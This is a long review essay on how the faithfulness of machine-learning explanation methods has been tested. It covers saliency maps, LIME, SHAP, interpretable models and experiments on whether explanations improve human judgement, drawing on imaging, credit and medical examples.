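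These maps can still look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a model. A viewer sees the outline of the bird and assumes that the network recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues explained this resemblance for a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at each pixel depends on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern differs between edges and even surfaces, so edges show up even when the weights are random. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the image itself, which leaves the image's shapes in the map.

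### Objections to the randomisation test

Critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but doubted that the test measured this properly. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images had confounded the results. An MNIST picture contains nothing but one digit, so even a random network responds mainly to the digit, and the correct maps for the trained and random networks may be alike.

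They designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the espresso's group and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

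This disproves the broadest version of the original finding, that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the weights. But for an ordinary photograph of one bird, the method would still produce much the same map from a trained network as from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues objected to how the test is scored. It commonly uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and a lower score after randomisation counts as better. They proved that maps of pure random noise achieve nearly the best possible score, because two patches of noise are unrelated. Gradient maps of deep networks may score well partly because they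 are also noisy.

Binder and colleagues also argued that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. The effect is even greater in networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When they randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed clearly correlated with the original scores. The objection is weaker once the randomisation reaches the bottom layer, and Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change even then.

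Binder and colleagues' own comparison is harder to dismiss. They blurred parts of each image and checked whether the network's output changed most where the map was brightest. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, but ranked below them under randomisation. The two tests therefore can't both reliably rank methods by faithfulness.

### Removing pixels and retraining

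When pixels are covered or deleted, a network trained on whole photographs may fail because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of holes reached 63.5%, so most of the drop had come from the unfamiliarity.

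Their test, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore trains new networks. The researchers used a saliency method to rank the pixels of every image, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method had found the pixels that matter, the new networks should do badly. They applied this to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs, Birdsnap and Food 101. The table gives the accuracy of the new networks, in per cent, after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

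| How the researchers chose the pixels to remove | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| At random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
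| VarGrad (gradient) | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. The last two rows are for methods that draw a gradient map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image and combine the maps. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both removed whole objects, while the basic methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring, mostly did no better than the basic methods.

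The basic methods did poorly partly for a technical reason. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. When they squared the values, which gives the same ranking as ignoring the signs, the basic methods did slightly better than random. The original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues already ignored the signs, so the worse-than-random result understates how well they perform, though slightly better than random is still poor.

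The new networks also differ from the one the maps were supposed to explain. Suppose the original recognised a bird by its beak alone, and the map correctly showed the beak. A network trained on birds without beaks could learn to use the wings, and its high accuracy would count against a faithful map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem of redundant information and removed pixels in several stages partly to detect it.

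Other researchers have suspected that the test favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on small photographs and found that removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not reduce accuracy. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did much better. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised that method's results to Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps both in this test and in ROAD, a later test meant to avoid its problems.

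### Chest X-rays and radiologists' markings

In medicine, a saliency map can seemingly be compared with a correct answer, because a radiologist can mark where the disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863 images). They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how much of the marked area it covered and how little of the rest.

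| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all markings, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The most damaging comparison is with the third row, which shows the score for ignoring the patient's X-ray and always pointing to where the disease usually is. Only XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions of an image, scored significantly higher than that on either dataset.

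Arun and colleagues also ran the randomisation test. A method passed if its maps for the trained and the fully randomised network were less alike than its maps for two different patients. Five of the eight methods failed on the collapsed lung dataset and two failed on the pneumonia dataset. The results were nearly the opposite of those for photographs. Guided Backpropagation passed on both datasets, while the plain gradient failed on collapsed lungs. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the test's outcome depends on the task.

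XRAI agreed best with the radiologists but failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so it was also one of the methods that depended least on what the network had learned. The noise problem that Binder and colleagues described may explain some of this failure, since maps made of large regions are bound to look more alike than speckled ones.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. On average, its overlap with the first two radiologists' markings was 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its brightest point fell inside the marked area 29.4% less often. The overlap was 76.2% worse for lung lesions,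 which are small, but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid. Saporta and colleagues suspected that Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse for X-rays, which are usually about 2,000 pixels wide.

These comparisons measure plausibility more than faithfulness. If a map misses the diseased area, the method may have misrepresented the network, or it may have correctly shown that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues described both possibilities but could not tell which had happened. The network's classifications of devices such as tubes and pacemakers were among its most accurate, but the brightest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time.

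Arun and colleagues give an example of how a faithful map could score poorly. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the condition from the tube. A map that highlighted the tube would then correctly show what the network used, but much of the tube may lie outside the area the radiologist marked. A map could also cover the diseased area perfectly while the network relied on the tube.

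### Cues that nobody suspects

The chest tube is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with it. The inventors of Grad-CAM had exposed one in their classifier of doctors and nurses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations would also alert someone who did not know what to look for.

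The researchers planted the cues themselves. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate age, for example, they stamped a hospital tag on every image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other X-rays made the network answer "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

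When an X-ray contained the tag, all four saliency methods tested highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between their maps and an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81 on the SSIM scale. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For normal networks, the similarity to the same ideal map was still between 0.46 and 0.61 on tagged hand X-rays and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the dog photographs. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it.

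An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for faulty and normal hand X-ray networks (similarity 0.75). The other three methods produced less similar maps (0.35 to 0.39), but that would not help her much because she has no normal network for comparison. Arun and colleagues also found that two networks trained separately on the same data can give maps that differ just as much.

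The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For a faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned about spurious cues. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how much the output depends on a concept chosen in advance. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and argued that some explanations may be effective.

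### Benchmarks in 2026

By 2026 some researchers who built image classifiers routinely checked their saliency maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) and *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases, both ran the randomisation test and compared Grad-CAM with a random ordering of the pixels on 200 images. For the comparison, they restored the pixels of a degraded image in each order and measured how quickly the network recovered its prediction, with 1 as the best possible score. For sign language, Grad-CAM scored 0.888 and the random order 0.605. For plant diseases, Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored 0.932 and 0.925, and the random order 0.902. Grad-CAM was clearly informative for the first network but barely better than chance for the second, so developers still need to test it on each new model, even if it has worked well on others.

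The scores also depend on the details of the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the patch size, what replaces the patches, and whether one tracks the score of the predicted or the correct class. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. The results therefore depend less on any single replacement, but all three can still produce images unlike those the network was trained on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers still measure faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One of them is completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies by construction.

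Researchers may trust a convincing map over a test that contradicts it. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested saliency methods on chest X-rays by keeping only the parts of the image each method had marked as important and measuring how well the network still predicted. Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.735, a random selection 0.683, and Grad-CAM only 0.594. The researchers had found Grad-CAM's heat maps more focused and easier to interpret, and because the scores conflicted with this impression, they advised caution in using the test.

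## Tests of LIME and SHAP, 2018 onwards

LIME and SHAP also work on tables of personal data, such as loan applications, where saliency maps do not work well. From 2018, researchers tested whether the two methods give similar people similar explanations, agree with other methods, and produce numbers that reflect what mattered to a decision. The methods often failed all three tests.

### Unstable explanations

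LIME makes its altered copies of a case at random, so each run fits its surrogate to slightly different data. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) therefore describes it as unstable by design, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites an experiment in which LIME coloured the same image differently from run to run. The general-purpose version of SHAP also involves chance, because it fills in the features it treats as unknown with data from a random sample of people.

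Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much this sample matters. For each case, they kept the model the same and drew five different samples of 100 people, a size often used in SHAP's official tutorials. In one example from German Credit, a public set of about 1,000 loan applications, the model was highly confident that the applicant was a bad risk. One run of SHAP ranked the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. Another ranked her savings, checking account and credit history highest, so a lender's letter listing three reasons could have given her three different ones after a rerun.

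The feature rankings changed more than the SHAP values did. When several features have nearly equal values, a small sampling error can reorder them, and a refused applicant usually sees only the top few. Larger samples reduce the error but take longer. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, computing one explanation for each of 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. At that speed, a lender with a few hundred refusals a day could run the method several times for each one.

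Explanations can also differ between people who are almost identical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near a case x for the neighbour x′ with the most different explanation, relative to its distance from x:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of numbers that makes up the explanation for x. If L is 10, some neighbour's explanation differs from e(x) by ten times as much as the neighbour differs from x.

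LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On pictures of handwritten digits, a little added noise barely changed the network's confidence but changed the explanations a lot, especially LIME's. Methods that only query the model were generally less stable than gradient methods. Some of LIME's instability may come from its own randomness, since two runs on the same picture would also differ.

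The model can also make explanations unstable. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved for several methods, including SHAP, that smoother models have stronger guarantees of stable explanations. If a lender requires 12 months in the same job, applicants with 11 and 12 months should get different explanations, even if they are otherwise similar.

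A stable explanation can still be wrong. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) reports a test of three explanation methods on models simple enough for researchers to read the correct explanation from them. LIME was the least stable of the three, but its explanations were the most accurate.

### Methods that disagree

When a model has few features, engineers can avoid sampling error by computing SHAP exactly. Krishna, Han and colleagues did this for models with seven features in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), but SHAP and other methods still gave different explanations of the same predictions.

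Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By this they usually meant that the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

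The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods. Their simplest measure is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. They also calculated the correlation between complete rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

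For a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk ratings from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but any two lists of five features chosen from seven must share at least three, so the score could not fall below 0.6. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both worked with the same large patches, but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001. Methods tended to disagree more when the model was more complicated or had more features.

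The methods calculate different things, so these results do not show that any of them was wrong. Someone who sees two conflicting explanations needs to know which calculation answers her question.

Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners often chose between conflicting explanations on grounds other than faithfulness. They showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the input's value, 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favours plausible explanations. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own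 work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Engineers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and still both be wrong about which features mattered to the model.

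### Misleading SHAP values

SHAP can mislead even without sampling error or a rival method. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that adding a redundant feature can change everyone's SHAP values without changing any decision. The applicant described earlier, who failed both of the lender's tests, got −0.125 for each. If her file also contains a flag for past arrears that always matches the column for missed payments, observational averaging gives each of the three columns −0.083. Her payment record's share of the total rises from a half to two-thirds, although the model treats her exactly as before.

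Interventional averaging avoids this if the model does not use the flag, but it can give the model figures that cannot all be true at once. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that is the product of two others. Similarly, SHAP could combine one applicant's debts and income with another applicant's debt-to-income ratio.

Even when a model has only one input, its SHAP value can mislead someone about the effect of changing it. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that gives an input x the score 2 − (x − 1)². The average input and the average score are both 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and her input gets a SHAP value of +2. She might conclude that raising x further would help, but any change to x would lower her score. In another example, the model multiplies two independent inputs that each average 0. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and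 each input gets a SHAP value of 0.5, despite the difference in size.

Huang and Marques-Silva made a more general criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They looked for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a model's answer whatever values the other features take. They called a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one such set. Exact SHAP values can be zero for relevant features and large for irrelevant ones.

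*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. The model answers "yes" only if the first feature is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes". When all four are "no", the model answers "no". The values of the last three features guarantee this answer whatever the first one is, so the first is irrelevant. But SHAP gives the first feature the largest score, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

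They then checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features whose output is not constant. Each function has 16 possible cases:

| Problem with the exact SHAP values | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature gets a value other than zero | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10% |
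| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one with the same sign | 11.65% | 1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest value of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The percentages of functions are higher than the percentages of cases because a function is counted if even one of its 16 cases is bad. The survey also gives every possible function equal weight, and many of them look nothing like a trained model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no features, but does not establish which kinds of function have this problem.

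SHAP's numbers in the four-feature example do have a correct interpretation. The model answers "yes" in 3 of the 16 possible cases, and in 3 of the 8 where the first feature is "no". Learning that the first feature is "no" therefore doubles the chance of a "yes", which is why its value is positive. But someone looking at a ranked list of reasons would naturally misread that value as a reason for the answer in this case.

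### Newer versions of SHAP

Hwang and colleagues also tested newer ways of choosing the people who supply missing values. One, called "compress then explain", selects a small group that represents the training data well. It made SHAP's numbers vary less, but left the rankings about as unstable as random samples did. Another replaces the sample with a few typical profiles. Its explanations varied less between runs, but could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Hwang and colleagues advise users to treat the result of a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations.

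Better sampling only brings SHAP closer to the same exact values, so scores that misstate relevance need a different fix. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes changing what the Shapley formula divides. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, built the tool nuSHAP on this idea. Each set of features gets a 1 if it guarantees the answer and a 0 if it does not, in place of the model's average output. An irrelevant feature then always gets a score of 0. In the four-feature example, the first feature gets 0 and the other three get a third each.

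Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a score from 0 for no overlap to 1 for full agreement. When SHAP's features were ranked by size, the average score was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.31 for census data on income and 0 for handwritten digits. They take the low scores as further evidence that SHAP misleads people, but that follows only if relevance is the right standard. Their prototype checks its guarantees only against a sample of cases, so a guarantee could fail for an input outside the sample.

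A refused applicant could not learn what to change even from exact nuSHAP values. If a lender requires applicants to pass two tests, an applicant who fails both gets a value of 0.5 for each test. She would get the same values from a lender that required her to pass only one of the tests, even though she would then have to fix only one problem instead of both.

### The argument from conflicting interests

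Bordt and colleagues argue that better methods would not solve the problem for refused applicants. Their argument has three premises:

1. A lender that may face a challenge wants an explanation that nobody can contest, while the applicant wants one that would expose a mistake.
2. The lender can choose among many defensible models, methods, settings and comparison groups, and the explanation depends on those choices.
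3. A complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so nobody can check the lender's explanation against the truth.

They conclude that the lender can pick the explanation that suits it best, and that the applicant cannot show that another is more correct.

Their experiments mostly support the premise about choice. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a collection of decision trees agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. In a small constructed example, comparing a person with her own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the weight from one feature to another.

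Companies and the people they assess do not always have opposing interests. A bank loses business when a data error leads it to refuse a good customer, so it has some reason to find the error. Bordt and colleagues also accept that people have reason to explain themselves honestly if others can test their explanations over many dealings, but refused applicants rarely have that chance. Kumar and colleagues note that other researchers have shown that a company can make its explanations hide a discriminatory rule.

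The premise about truth does not rule out regulation. Bordt and colleagues accept that outsiders can reject a method whose explanations do not depend on the model. Regulators could also limit a lender's discretion by prescribing the method and the comparison group, though the lender would still choose the model. For scorecards, the commentary on America's Regulation B comes close to prescribing both, since it names two acceptable comparison groups.

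If examiners can run the model themselves, Bordt and colleagues advise them to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups. These tests would not tell an applicant why the lender refused her.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The 2019 version of Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* proposed that for some high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black-box model if an interpretable one, which needs no separate explanation, performs as well.

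Rudin's evidence on recidivism comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. The three-rule model it produced from Florida court data predicts that anyone with more than three previous offences will be arrested again within two years. A defendant can check the number of offences against the court record, and a judge can consider whether the rule is fair. With COMPAS, Rudin argued, typing errors in the input data sometimes determine bail or parole decisions.

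In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition with Google and several universities. The organisers supplied data on home equity loans and asked teams to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University found that it did not need a black box. Rudin and Joanna Radin reported in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that the accuracy of neural networks and interpretable models differed by less than one percentage point, within the margin of error. The team instead submitted an interpretable model made of smaller models that people could read separately, and did not win the main competition, but FICO gave it a separate award.

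Krishna and colleagues built their models for another purpose, but the results give some independent support. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does, predicted COMPAS's risk ratings with 84% accuracy, the same as a neural network. On German Credit it reached 74%, against 69% to 75% for three more complex models, but that test had only 200 applicants, so the differences mean little.

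Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many models fit about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This makes it worth looking for an interpretable model, but does not guarantee that one exists for every problem.

### Replies to Rudin

The examples from credit and criminal justice use tables in which each column has a clear meaning. A single pixel or word means much less, and deep networks are often more accurate than simple models on images and text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that in many fields an interpretable model is no longer an option, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model.

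Leonelli proposes using a language model to read the documents and a separate, readable probability model to do the reasoning. In his example, a benefits application, the readable model would use facts such as employment, income and residency. If the language model misread a payslip, however, the readable model could reason correctly from the wrong income. Leonelli acknowledges that reliably translating text into such facts is an unsolved problem.

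Another reply is that interpretable models would expose trade secrets. A company can charge for COMPAS partly because competitors cannot see how it works, whereas anyone could copy a published list of three rules. Rudin acknowledged that this gives companies a reason to prefer black-box models. But a company can use an interpretable model without publishing it. American lenders have long kept the points on their scorecards secret while giving applicants accurate reasons for decisions.

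Defenders of SHAP can also cite its use in debugging, which Bordt and colleagues accept. An engineer can test what SHAP suggests. If it gives a high value to a column that should not matter, such as an application's reference number, she can remove the column, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy on new cases changes. Kumar and colleagues also accept that SHAP may help people start an investigation, but they doubt that it can directly answer questions such as whether a model is biased.

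## Experiments on people who receive explanations

An engineer can catch SHAP's errors by testing its explanations, but only if she doubts them enough to run the test. An explanation may make people better at judging when a model is right, or it may just make them trust the model more. Many studies measure only trust, which doesn't show whether the model deserved it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found that 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

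To test judgement, researchers have to include some wrong advice and count how often people accept it, which they call over-reliance. For a decision with two options, the effect of an explanation on people's accuracy is

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of the model's advice that is correct, a is how much more often people accept correct advice when they see an explanation, and b is how much more often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and its explanations raise acceptance by 2 percentage points when it is right and by 10 when it is wrong. People gain 1.68 points of accuracy from accepting more correct advice and lose 1.6 from accepting more wrong advice, so they follow the model more often but their accuracy barely changes. An explanation that improved their judgement would lead them to accept wrong advice less often, making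 b negative.

### Data scientists

Data scientists, the people who use explanation tools most, seem to trust them too much. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists look for common faults in models and data, and surveyed another 197. Some used SHAP and others used additive models from Microsoft's InterpretML. Participants tended to over-trust both tools. An additive model's curves describe it exactly, so unfaithful explanations can't fully account for the over-trust.

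*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

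Experience may help. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found that novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously. This does not establish that the experts caught more errors.

### Doctors and a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure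 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions came from systematically biased models.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. That figure includes any help from the predictions, so it overstates what the explanations added. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

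The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted the models' reliance on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the prediction. So even an explanation that correctly exposes a model's mistake may not help people who haven't been trained to read it.

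Results for brain scans are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

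### Simple models and flat prices

Rudin's alternative to post-hoc explanation, an interpretable model, has had mixed results with lay users. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw the weights, while others saw a black box. Except for one unusual flat, everyone saw the same flats and predicted prices, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

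The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On ordinary flats they would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this flat much too high. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw a black box did, although one might expect seeing the weight to help them notice the problem. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

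Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the flat was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

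The weights described the model accurately, so these experiments test how well people use a faithful explanation. They do not refute Rudin, who wants interpretable models partly so that auditors and defendants can check them. The participants were online workers doing a short task for a flat fee, and a defendant with a lawyer has more time and a stronger motive to look for mistakes. But publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that someone using it will notice when it is wrong.

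### Models about as good as their users

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of them and noticed that the model had been more accurate than the people in every case. Three of the eight show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model and its explanations |
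| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutritional content | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In all three, the model would have done better without a human. When a model is much more accurate than the people it advises, they become more accurate by accepting more of its advice, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. For example, if a model is right 87% of the time and its explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points, people gain 7.4 points of accuracy.

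Bansal and colleagues tested whether people working with a model could beat both people alone and the model alone. They chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that copying the model would not be enough. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance exam. About 100 people completed each version of each task. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had supposedly influenced the model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of the researchers, had helped invent LIME.

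On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations also did not significantly improve on the confidence score for book reviews or exam questions. In case LIME's highlights were too poor to help, Bansal and colleagues replaced them with phrases that one of them had picked by hand, but accuracy still did not rise significantly.

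Participants nonetheless liked some of the explanations, so a company that surveyed its staff would have concluded that they worked. Among participants judging beer reviews, 70% called the model's assistance useful when it came with hand-made explanations that also argued for a second answer when the model was unsure, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. The gap was similar for books (65% against 49%) and exam questions (63% against 45%).

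Bansal and colleagues found that explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is why overall accuracy had barely changed. This is a concern for legal safeguards that rely on a human reviewer, such as the GDPR's right to human intervention. A bank employee may be less likely to overturn a mistaken refusal after reading a convincing explanation for it.

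### When explanations helped

Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. If so, the improvement would depend on how easy the mistakes were to spot as well as on the explanations. A loan officer rarely gets feedback as quickly as these participants did, because a refused applicant has no chance to repay.

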